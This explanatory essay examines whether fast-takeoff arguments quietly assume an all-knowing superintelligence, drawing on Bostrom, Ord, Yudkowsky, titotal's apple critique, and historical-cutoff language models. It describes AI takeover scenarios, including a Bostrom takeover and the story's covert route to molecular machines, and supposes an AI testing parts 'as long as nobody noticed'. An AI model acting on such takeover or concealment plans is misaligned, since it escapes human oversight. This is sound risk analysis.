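# Does a superintelligence have to be all-knowing? What takeoff arguments assume about the planner's knowledge

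## What an all-knowing planner would know, and who assumes one

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for decades about how such a system might arise and what it could then do. Much of the argument concerns takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI with decisive power over the world, and how long it would take. Scenarios in the literature range from minutes to centuries.

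Part of that spread comes from disagreement about how quickly AI systems could improve one another. Another part, which gets less attention, comes from different assumptions about what the system knows at the start. An all-knowing planner already has every fact its plan needs, so it can start building immediately. A bounded-knowledge planner lacks some of those facts and has to run experiments, survey sites, build prototypes and repair what breaks, which takes time however clever it is. Many arguments for a fast takeoff look quite different depending on which planner they assume.

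The standard definitions of superintelligence do not require it to be all-knowing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at a rising pace. He compared the machine with the cleverest human, who is ignorant of most things. A machine could surpass every living chemist at chemistry and still not know the melting point of a compound that nobody has made.

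The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most later writers use this definition, which is also a comparison with people. Bostrom expects the core design of any generally intelligent machine to include the ability to learn and to deal with uncertain information, neither of which would be much use to an all-knowing mind. He also describes a "collective superintelligence", made up of a large number of smaller minds working together, and accepts that it might get a few of the biggest questions entirely wrong and end in collapse.

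His takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to modern sources of information, and it ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists his three speeds as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Because the endpoint is a level of intelligence, anyone who wants to conclude that the AI then remakes the physical world must also explain how it gets from being very capable to having working mines, factories and machines. The facts a planner lacks at that stage may differ in kind from those it needed to improve its own software.

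### Four kinds of knowledge

"Knowing everything" covers at least four kinds of knowledge, and a planner gets them in different ways. A contractor building a footbridge over a stream needs some of each.

A contractor may have a bridge's drawings, the weight of its deck and the stiffness of its steel. Together these determine whether the bridge will sway when a crowd walks across it, but the contractor won't know the answer until somebody does the calculation. Philosophers call a reasoner logically omniscient if it already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Only computation separates a real planner from logical omniscience, so a faster or better mind gains most in working out the consequences of what it already knows.

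General laws and engineering facts are different. For example, how long a new anti-corrosion coating lasts when road salt splashes it every winter is the same for any bridge under the same conditions, so once someone has found the answer, everyone can look it up. But no one can derive it from the drawings. A superb chemist might narrow the range from theory, but someone would still have to test specimens in a salt chamber. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, give the reason in passing: one should trust a theory only in the regimes where people have tested it.

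An all-knowing planner would also have local knowledge, which consists of facts about particular places, machines, materials and people. Much of it is unwritten. For example, an old water main crosses the east bank a metre from where the map shows it. The retired foreman who laid it remembers this, but no textbook mentions it. A very intelligent contractor will suspect the map and choose a good spot for a trial pit, but somebody still has to dig the pit or phone the foreman.

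Finally, an all-knowing planner would know the future, including whether the stream will flood in the week when the crane is on hire. Some of the answer follows from things one could measure today, but some of it is beyond any forecaster, because small measurement errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. The contractor copes by building in the dry season and keeping a spare week, which is a good substitute for foresight but adds a week to the schedule.

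These kinds of knowledge are easier to separate in practice than in many people's picture of a perfect intelligence. That picture goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the situation of every being, and was vast enough to analyse all this information. To such an intellect nothing would be uncertain. Laplace assumes the general laws, the local knowledge and the computation, and the future then follows from them. He does not explain here how the intellect learned the positions of the atoms, and greater powers of analysis would supply only the computation.

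### The charge that authors assume omniscience quietly

Heninger and Johnson quote Laplace as one reason people overrate intelligence. They complain that discussions of superintelligence often treat its power as practically unbounded without arguing for it. They grant that the assumption has some support, since it would be suspicious if humans happened to be near the maximum possible intelligence, and AI systems already beat people at some tasks. But they dispute the inference from unbounded thinking to unbounded skill in dealing with the world.

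They define superintelligence much more strongly than Bostrom does. Their superintelligence has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or as much computing power, memory and bandwidth as one likes, and only the laws of physics constrain it. They choose this definition because any limit on such a machine is also a limit on every weaker one. They then distinguish two reasons a machine might have little room to outdo people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even the superintelligence does it badly, which they call a low ceiling.

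This is sound as an upper bound, but it covers less than the title suggests. Their case rests on chaos theory and is mainly about prediction, so it applies to knowledge of the future and has little bearing on the coating or the water main. They chose prediction because they thought a superintelligence would have an unusually large advantage there and a limit would be more surprising. Gaps in more mundane knowledge may matter more for arguments about factories and laboratories.

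The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a narrower charge and aims it at the literature on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build or improve their successors. Most of his paper is mathematics about how fast such a loop can run. Near the end he asks where it would stop, and lists the ceilings at which AI capability might level off:

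- The limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game in which the other side starts with a big enough advantage, and might face hopeless prediction problems in systems that are chaotic or full of other agents.
- The limits of intelligence for a given stock of resources. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it is slow.
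- The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some other design would.
- Training data. The data that developers have, or could collect while the explosion is under way, leaves out a great deal, especially what people cannot put into words and what depends on context.
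- Limitations in the AI that starts the process, which might stall the ascent before it gets to any of the others.

Ord observes that people sometimes tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at the top of this list, and then use "assumptions like omniscience or perfect rationality" to model what the resulting system would do. This involves two separate mistakes. The first is to assume that the process runs all the way to the highest ceiling, when it might level off far lower, and different explosions might level off at different heights. The second is to forget that even the highest ceiling is well short of omniscience. Someone with good grounds for expecting an optimal reasoner would therefore still be wrong to model it as all-knowing.

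Only some of the ceilings concern knowledge. The entry on training data comes closest to the contractor's problem. It covers information that people can't put into words or that makes sense only in context, which is pretty much what the retired foreman knows. Ord concludes that a very intelligent system might be unable to learn certain skills because nobody has the training data for them.

In these passages, neither Ord nor AI Impacts says who assumes an all-knowing planner, which makes the charge hard to check. A scenario in Bostrom's book shows how someone could make the assumption without stating it. Near the end of a takeover, an AI that no longer fears human interference starts construction projects with nanotechnology factories, and "perhaps within days or weeks" it has covered the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, supercomputing facilities and rocket launchers. Bostrom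 offers this as an illustration and warns readers against fixating on the details. In the same chapter, he grants that an AI built for engineering might need a wide range of abilities to cope with unanticipated bugs and malfunctions and to get its materials. So he does not think the machine knows everything, but a schedule of days leaves almost no time for setbacks such as a launcher failing its first test or a reactor site turning out to have soft ground.

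He could reply that machines that build at molecular speed also test at molecular speed. That may be true, but it is a claim about test time, which is how long one experiment or trial build takes to produce a result, and it needs its own argument. When a takeoff story does tacitly assume omniscience, the assumption is more likely to be in the timetable than in the definition of superintelligence.

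### Headroom is a different claim

Few authors say outright that a superintelligence would be all-knowing, and some of the best-known defenders of fast takeoff deny it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, writes that a superintelligence would presumably not be infinitely smart, infinitely fast or all-knowing. He adds that "bounded" does not imply "small", since a supernova's temperature is also finite but far too high for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

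Yudkowsky measures a superintelligence against humans rather than assuming it is omniscient. Its estimates should be so good that no human or group of humans can tell in which direction they are wrong. It may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a person has no grounds to expect its guess to be ten per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since the machine will already have taken that into account. He applies the same standard to action. If a human can think of a plan that would serve the machine's goals better, that is a strong reason to doubt that the machine will follow the worse one.

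This standard rules out a lazy version of the objection about knowledge, in which a superintelligence orders ten thousand pumps of an untried design and then discovers that they all leak. Any competent plant manager could avoid this by ordering one pump first. A machine of the kind Yudkowsky describes would have a fair idea of which facts it lacked, and would include tests in its schedule. A critic is therefore more likely to find delay and expense in its plans than stupid mistakes.

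The comparison still has a gap, which Yudkowsky's own example shows. He writes that knowing better than a superintelligence is at least as implausible as predicting a 20 per cent rise in Microsoft's share price six months ahead "without any private information". But local knowledge is private information, so the foreman can locate the water main better than a superintelligence can until it asks him or digs. The claim that no human can out-guess the machine can be relied on only where the machine has the evidence that the humans have.

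For many arguments about risk this hardly matters, because they assume only that a superintelligence has an advantage over people. A chess program beats every grandmaster without having solved chess. Commenters made similar points on the forum LessWrong, under its copy of the AI Impacts essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. Heninger and Johnson had suggested that unpredictable human behaviour might make manipulation harder for a superintelligence. One commenter answered that plenty of ordinary humans manipulate others very well, so a ceiling on prediction would not protect anyone from smart, fast and determined machines. Another pointed out that a sensible user of a superintelligent question-answering system would ask for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

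The defence is strongest for contests. To outwit a government, a planner only has to plan better than that government, whose ignorance works in the planner's favour. But if nobody yet knows whether a furnace lining will crack at a certain temperature, it doesn't help the planner to be better informed than every human metallurgist. Arguments about persuasion, hacking or strategy therefore need only a relative advantage in knowledge. Arguments about building things at great speed depend on what the planner knows in absolute terms, although a planner that builds slowly by its own standards may still be much too fast for the people who want to stop it.

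The AI Impacts essay opens with the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans, meaning that a machine could do vastly better than people in nearly all domains, and then sets out to show that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. Another commenter in the same discussion replied that these are separate claims and endorsed both. The commenter's example was an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans, all cooperating, each thinking at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of remote-controlled robot bodies. Such a system would be ignorant of a great many things but immensely more capable than the present human population.

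Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that many tasks still offer ample headroom, and the two ideas do coincide on a single task, because if nobody can do it well, nobody can do it much better than a human. But the objection is right about the general case. Even a low ceiling may depend on how someone has defined the task. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence logically can't beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, but that it might sabotage the other player in a real game it badly wanted to win.

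In an invented example that ignores construction time, a project takes a human team ten years, with eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for the results of tests that have to be run one after another. A bounded-knowledge planner that thinks a thousand times as fast does the thinking in three days and then waits two years. If it also designs its tests well enough to skip half of them, it finishes in about a year. An all-knowing planner skips all the tests and finishes in three days. Headroom alone cuts ten years to one, which is a dramatic acceleration by ordinary standards. Cutting that year to three days requires more than headroom, and an author who claims it has to explain where the missing test results came from.

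*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues more generally that limited foresight is compatible with rapid progress. The 2016 paper responds to writers who argue that uncertainty grows as one looks further ahead, so that extra intelligence soon stops helping. It accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that humans may be far from them and that getting from below human level to above it may not take long. It concludes that an AI system might plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. Its support for this is the absence of any non-trivial lower bound on the time required, which is weak evidence that it would happen quickly.

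The same paper also contains some of the best support for the other side. It reviews research on human experts and concludes that practice without feedback doesn't produce skill. Weather forecasters become good at their job because they learn within days whether they were right. Intelligence analysts and clinical psychologists often never find out, and they perform poorly in research on expertise. According to the paper, AI systems will probably resemble people in this, because they too have to learn the regularities of the world and cannot calculate every possibility. If so, how well a machine learns any field will depend partly on how soon results are available, if they ever are.

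### Three questions for any takeoff argument

Authors rarely list what they assume the planner knows, so a reader has to work it out from the plan, checking whether each step requires a calculation, a general fact, local knowledge or a forecast. Assuming that the planner can do unlimited calculation is fairly modest by the standards of this literature, but it is entirely different from assuming that the planner knows the condition of every machine tool in a country.

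*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay by one of Bostrom's critics, dismisses the idea that AI research could go from clearly below human level to clearly above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects do not work over timescales that short. The evidence comes from human projects, and the critic concedes that future technology might change these timescales somewhat, but it is still reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who predict such a fast takeoff. Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff divides the design effort that goes into a system by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. The formula has no separate term for what the planner doesn't know, so if an improvement has to wait a year for an experiment, that year must count as high recalcitrance. An author who assumes low recalcitrance is therefore also assuming that the planner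 needs to find out little.

A planner that must acquire its knowledge has to wait for test results, and thinking fast makes that wait longer in one sense. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to a mind that did what humans do, only faster. For a mind running a million times as fast as a human one, a week-long materials test would seem to last about 19,000 years. The mind could use that time to work out everything that followed from the data it already had, and might then need fewer tests, though how many fewer depends on the problem. The delay also depends on whether the tests can run at the same time. A thousand week-long tests run in parallel may delay a plan by only a week, while fifty that each depend on the one before will delay it by almost a year.

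## Working out physics and molecular machines without experiments

A planner waiting for a test result can go back over the data it already has. Yudkowsky thinks it would find far more there than people expect. He argued this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, reprinted on the website Read the Sequences. Its passage about a webcam and a falling apple has become a standard example of a superintelligence working out physics by thought alone.

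### The webcam and the apple

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. Stars across the sky begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a sequence whose timing makes sense only from Earth. Each change carries one bit. After a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits the flickering stops, and people study the resulting grid for ten years. They are left with two theories. The grid may be a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a simple computation that runs on a grid of cells. Then a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits are strong evidence against the automaton theory. After the third grid, people have to make major changes to the physics they had inferred for the objects. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

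Yudkowsky argues that human scientists, even Einstein, use only a tiny part of the information in their evidence. One reason he gives is that mathematicians often invent the structures physics needs before anyone has a use for them, as Bernhard Riemann did with the curved geometries that Einstein later used. A mind with enough mathematics might therefore already have the right theory available. He also points out that the formal limits on learning allow far more than human science achieves. Under those limits, one bit can on average eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

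Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is narrower than its reputation suggests. He says that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as curved spacetime, by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not favoured over Newtonian mechanics. The machine might even guess it from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends. He doesn't say that the machine would believe general relativity, or that three frames would confirm it.

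New data also matter more in the story than its moral suggests. A planet of geniuses spends ten years unable to choose between two theories, and then two minutes of flickering give them reason to favor one. Their physicists also devise their own tests by showing bright students only the first 32 rows of a grid and judging the students' theories by how well they predict the other 224.

### What a few frames can settle

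The most detailed reply comes from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. He reads the passage as the stronger claim that the machine would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its hypotheses after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent chance after one frame of an apple and one of grass. He reads it this way because a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations, so they matter only if the machine could use them to achieve something. This reading of Yudkowsky's sentence is debatable, but his test is the right one for a planner, because a theory that merely appears on a list of possibilities is no basis for building anything.

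The essay goes through the frames in order and accepts that the machine could learn a lot from the first few. One image rules out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, points near its centre have moved further than points near its edge, some markings have vanished on one side, and new ones have appeared on the other. The machine could guess from this that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that speeds change, which would let the machine start forming theories of acceleration.

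After that, extra frames quickly become less informative. The 2,001st frame of an apple falling with constant acceleration adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Even three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration will fit any three positions at equal intervals. The machine needs a fourth frame to check.

Suppose that it gets that fourth frame and more, and becomes certain that apples accelerate downwards at a steady rate. Newton's law makes a much larger claim, that all masses attract one another with a force that weakens as the square of the distance. titotal lists other theories that would produce the same video:

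- The camera is on a spaceship that accelerates at a constant rate.
- The ground exerts a constant force on everything.
- The ground attracts objects through some unseen property that resembles electric charge.
- Objects naturally accelerate unless something stops them.

Newton's explanation looks worse than these alternatives because it requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view. A video of two apples falling side by side even seems to count against it, since they don't appear to move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. (The essay makes the resulting acceleration about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) Over ten seconds this force would move each apple about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes on it billions of times harder.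 Ordinary webcam footage wouldn't reveal such a small effect. Henry Cavendish did measure such a force in the 1790s, but he needed a torsion balance, a 160-kilogram ball and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

General relativity is even harder to infer, because the classic evidence for it was two tiny effects, a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun.

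When several theories fit the frames, the machine can still make progress by reasoning. It might work out that two similar theories predict different shadows, then check the frames again. It can also work out which new observation would distinguish them. But if two theories predict the same pixels to within the camera's noise, no amount of further analysis of the frames can distinguish them.

Einstein, though, started from the same ambiguity as the spaceship example. He later called the idea that acceleration mimics gravity his happiest thought. A machine that noticed it couldn't tell the spaceship from the attracting ground, and asked whether any local experiment could, would be close to his equivalence principle. It would have a reason to consider general relativity but no reason yet to believe it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wrote.

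### Counting the bits

Defenders of the apple passage usually turn to Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of ideal learning that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that outputs observations. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight, and the reasoner then updates on the data. For two theories A and B, the comparison comes to this:

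log₂ odds of A over B = (length of B − length of A) + log₂ [P(data given A) ÷ P(data given B)]

Defenders of this claim argue that the laws of physics take far fewer bits to write down than an image does. A program for general relativity and quantum theory might fit in a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, while one uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds over seven million bits. They conclude that this is surely enough data to identify the right 8,000-bit program.

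The second term of the formula shows why it may not be. Data favour one theory over another only if the theories assign them different probabilities. Most of the seven million bits record where the speckles are on the apple, how the light falls and how noisy the sensor is. If general relativity and "things fall at this rate" give all of that the same probability, the second term is zero and program length alone sets the odds. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on. Yudkowsky's own limits on correlation and redundancy imply the same thing, so the two accept the same formalism but disagree about how much evidence of physics a picture of an apple contains.

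The programs also have to output pixels, which a law of gravity doesn't do by itself. The full program has to describe a lens, a sensor with red, green and blue filters, a light source and an apple, plus a planet if the law is Newton's. These descriptions could easily take more bits than the laws. An ideal reasoner minimises the total number of bits, so it may well prefer a crude law that applies directly to the pixels, such as "the red patch gains this much speed per frame". Stating that rate to within one per cent takes about seven bits.

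A universal law takes longer to state than a crude rule, but it can make the total description shorter if it explains many different things. Suppose Newton's law and the planet it has to assume take 500 bits more than the crude rule, and each new kind of phenomenon they explain (tides, the Moon's orbit, the paths of comets) saves 100 bits. Newton's law then gives the shorter description only if it explains more than five new kinds. A video of an apple contains one phenomenon, and the crude rule already covers it. Nobody has worked out the real numbers, but Newton's evidence included the Moon and the tides, which the video doesn't show.

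The same arithmetic makes it hard to say what "under direct consideration" means. Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight before the first frame arrives, so in one sense the claim is trivially true. A more useful reading requires the hypothesis to have enough weight to be worth acting on, and a theory 500 bits longer than its rival starts out about 10^150 times less likely.

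Defenders can reasonably answer that general relativity may not be much longer. Its field equations fit on one line and look complicated mostly to people used to flat space. A mind fluent in every branch of geometry might measure their length quite differently, because program length depends on the programming language. The theory guarantees only that changing the language shifts all lengths by no more than a fixed amount. That shift stops mattering with enough data, but after three frames it could determine the result.

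They can also argue that a webcam picture of an apple is indirect evidence about the laws of physics, because those laws must allow both apples and people who build webcams. Apples depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky describes the limiting case, a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those that contain the observation. No physical machine could do this, and he adds that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, against any superintelligence coming remotely close to using its senses efficiently.

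titotal has a different answer, which is that the two pictures in the essay are computer graphics. The code that produced them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that inferred general relativity from them would have made a lucky guess about the programmer's world, and it would be wrong about the one in the pictures.

### What Einstein had to work with

As titotal grants, a real AI system wouldn't be confined to three frames. It would have read the scientific literature, so the practical question is how far thought can go beyond a large stock of other people's measurements. The discovery of general relativity is a good case to examine because Einstein needed so few new measurements.

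In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) uses Einstein's work on gravity to argue that discovery is more than compressing data. When Einstein started in 1907, Newton's theory had one known failure, Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost none to reduce. Einstein was bothered instead by a conceptual conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and the new field theories of electromagnetism.

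This looks like strong support for Yudkowsky. A human with no special access to data reached the right theory largely by thinking. He was also slow, and a better mind would have avoided much of the delay. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close to the final equations, but they rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields and lost two years. Zahavy thinks that a modern language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly do the derivation. He sees choosing the assumptions as the bottleneck, and believes language models are structurally unable to do it. His claim that they are unable to do it goes well beyond his evidence, which is mostly one historical case.

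But Einstein had few errors to explain because he had so many good measurements. Newton had checked to one part in a thousand that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, Laplace to one in ten million, and Loránd Eötvös to one in a billion. This equality makes the equivalence principle believable. A webcam could perhaps establish it to one part in a hundred. Einstein also had Maxwell's equations and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. People had built special apparatus for these measurements, and he could read the results in a library.

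Einstein's first test also relied on existing data. In November 1915 he used his new equations to calculate the drift in Mercury's orbit, and the result matched observations made decades earlier. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI systems, calls this a very good "postdiction", since Einstein had adjusted nothing to get the number. Physicists still wanted the theory to predict something new, and testing such a prediction had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919. If Einstein had worked faster, he would have finished the theory years earlier but waited longer for the eclipse to test it.

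Quantum gravity is the present-day version of this problem. Physicists have elaborate candidate theories, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment that distinguishes between them. The physicist argues that an AI system might well add a better candidate, but that one that agrees with all existing data would still have to be tested against "data nobody has taken yet".

Five days after that essay appeared, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, developed with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra using roughly 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the proposal covers gravity in empty space, purportedly gives finite answers where calculations normally give infinities, and recovers both Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for black-hole entropy.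 The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the preprint a publicity stunt. Even if every step is correct, recovering Einstein's equations wouldn't distinguish the theory from its rivals, since any serious candidate has to do that.

Mathematical results can be checked without experiments. IO+ also reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had stood for 56 years, and used the proof-checking software Lean to confirm that its reasoning was sound. Such progress shows that machines are getting very good at working out consequences, but not how quickly they could learn new facts about nature.

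### Models that stop reading before Einstein

One could test the rediscovery claim directly by training a model only on texts from before relativity and seeing whether it finds the theory. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test like this with a cutoff of 1911, and several groups have now built models trained only on texts from before a past cutoff date.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern language model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. A small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much difference that later knowledge makes. A model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) saw five pairs of scientific proposals and had to choose which proposal in each pair reinterpreted the existing picture. One pair set relativity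 against Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, and two were invented controls. With the real names in place, the model chose correctly in 87 per cent of 60 trials. With every name changed, it scored 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Relativity was the one exception. The model got it right every time in every version, because the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies the theory whatever the variables are called. Relativity therefore looks like an especially poor subject for testing a modern model. This test used a single mid-sized model with twelve trials per case, and a stronger one might do better on the disguised versions.

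Training a model from scratch on old texts is a cleaner test. GPT-1900 is the most direct attempt to do this for physics. According to its Hugging Face model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, it has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer then trained it further on physics texts, taught it to answer physics questions, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, on problems about contradictions. It can handle 2,048 tokens at a time, or a few pages. A model this small could fail to find relativity for many reasons that would not apply to a superintelligence, so a failure would be weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

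A success would also need careful interpretation, because the examiner knows the answer. Someone who writes a problem in 2026 about a contradiction in Victorian physics knows which contradictions led to important discoveries, whereas Einstein had to pick his from a large number of puzzles, most of which did not. Zahavy makes a related point. He grants that an AI could flag the conflict between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, but says that spotting the conflict is different from knowing how to resolve it.

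The larger historical models' cutoff dates don't suit the test well. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, which *Introducing talkie* describes as a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text could include discussions of both of Einstein's theories. TypewriterLM, the subject of *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has a more promising date, which falls between special relativity in 1905 and the final equations of general relativity in 1915. But Einstein and Grossmann published their near-miss at general relativity in the middle of 1913, so testers would have to make sure that paper wasn't in the training data.

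Collections of old texts also contain newer material. A book from 1925 may carry a preface from 1960, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. The developers of talkie used a classifier to remove such material, but the model still picked up facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a current model, judged talkie's answers during later training, which might have added a little more modern knowledge.

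Checking for leaks is difficult too. *A Language Model from 1913* tests models with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, and finds that the historical models generally don't recall events after their cutoffs. It warns that this cannot rule out leakage, partly because failing to recall later events is evidence only if the model can recall earlier ones.

So the experiment that would bear most directly on Yudkowsky's claim still needs a much more capable model, clean training data and an examiner who gives no hints. The number of surviving texts from before 1911 may limit how capable such a model can get. Even a clear success would come from a model that had read thousands of physics papers, which is very different from learning physics from a webcam.

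### Molecular machines at the first attempt

The humans in *That Alien Message* live in a simulation on the aliens' computer and think enormously faster than the aliens do. They read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had". They then solve the aliens' equivalent of the protein-folding problem, practise engineering in simulation, and trick someone outside into making the first molecular machines, which build better ones. The takeover lasts three alien days, or half a billion human years, and nothing the humans design fails.

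The idea of molecular machinery comes largely from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who set it out in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and the technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). He points out that living cells are full of molecular machines, including the ribosome, a programmable one that assembles proteins from instructions. So machines at this scale are possible, and Drexler argues that engineers could build much stiffer and faster ones.

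Drexler also has a good answer to the problem of missing knowledge. A scientist has to explain whatever nature contains, but an engineer can choose to use only structures whose behaviour theory predicts well, and add wide safety margins. Drexler applied this to proteins in a 1981 paper. Predicting how a natural protein folds was far beyond anyone at the time, but a designer needed only to find some proteins that folded predictably.

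This reduces what a planner needs to know but sacrifices some performance. It doesn't show that a first attempt would work. *Nanosystems* aims to establish what physics permits, and it describes a sequence of intermediate tools that people would have to develop first. In 2006, a review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the error rates, speeds or efficiencies that such manufacturing would achieve, and recommended funding experimental demonstrations.

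Yudkowsky has used molecular machines as an example of how a superintelligence might act on the world quickly, with human laboratories making the first parts. He returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They again treat living things as proof that self-copying machinery is possible, and they insist that their conclusion doesn't depend on any particular technology, just as a person can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves it will make.

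In the same book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress how hard it is to get something right without a realistic test. They argue that people will probably fail to make a superintelligence safe at the first attempt, and they compare the task with running nuclear reactors and building space probes, which engineers can't reach to repair after launch. Competent teams have lost probes through faults that no ground test revealed. It's fair to ask why an AI's first molecular machines wouldn't have such faults too.

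The AI would be a better engineer, which is part of the answer. It could presumably also test its parts one at a time and retry after failures, as long as nobody noticed, but its timetable would then depend on how long each test takes.

### What a simulation can replace

A planner might try to avoid that wait by simulating its designs on a computer. In principle, quantum mechanics determines how any arrangement of atoms will behave, so a planner that seems to lack a fact about chemistry may only need to calculate it. If such calculations took little compute, the planner could work out nearly all the facts it needed for molecular design instead of learning them from experiments.

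Exact calculations can take a lot of computation. Describing a system of n interacting parts, each with two possible states, takes 2^n numbers. For 50 parts that is about 10^15, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Intelligence doesn't help much if the answer really requires all those numbers.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most widely used is density functional theory, whose computing time usually grows with about the cube of the number of electrons. A form of coupled-cluster theory is more accurate, and chemists often treat it as the standard, but its computing time grows with the seventh power, so doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the work by 128. A superintelligence would surely find better approximations than people have, and quantum computers might help with some problems, but it would still be hard to know when to trust the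 results.

Small errors in a calculated energy barrier matter because the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on that barrier. At room temperature, an error of one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists regard as very good accuracy, changes the predicted rate about fivefold. An error of four kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of several hundred. Within that range of error, a machine that must perform one reaction and avoid a dozen similar ones could either work well or seize up. Drexler's margins help if the planner knows how large its errors are. Chemists usually learn this by comparing a method's predictions with measurements.

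Some of the information the planner needs isn't in the equations. A perfect simulation can predict what happens to a surface with a given arrangement of atoms, but somebody has to discover which arrangement the real surface has and what impurities came with the materials. titotal concludes from the apple example that observations must be fit for purpose, which often means isolating one variable with specially built equipment. He writes that an AI with the same information could do science "way, way faster" than people have, but not "without the actual experiments".

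### Proteins as evidence for both sides

People often used to cite protein folding as something even a superintelligence might not manage. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and simulating the process atom by atom was too slow to be practical for most proteins. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments, which had often taken months or years for a single protein. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he now heard the protein-folding objection less often.

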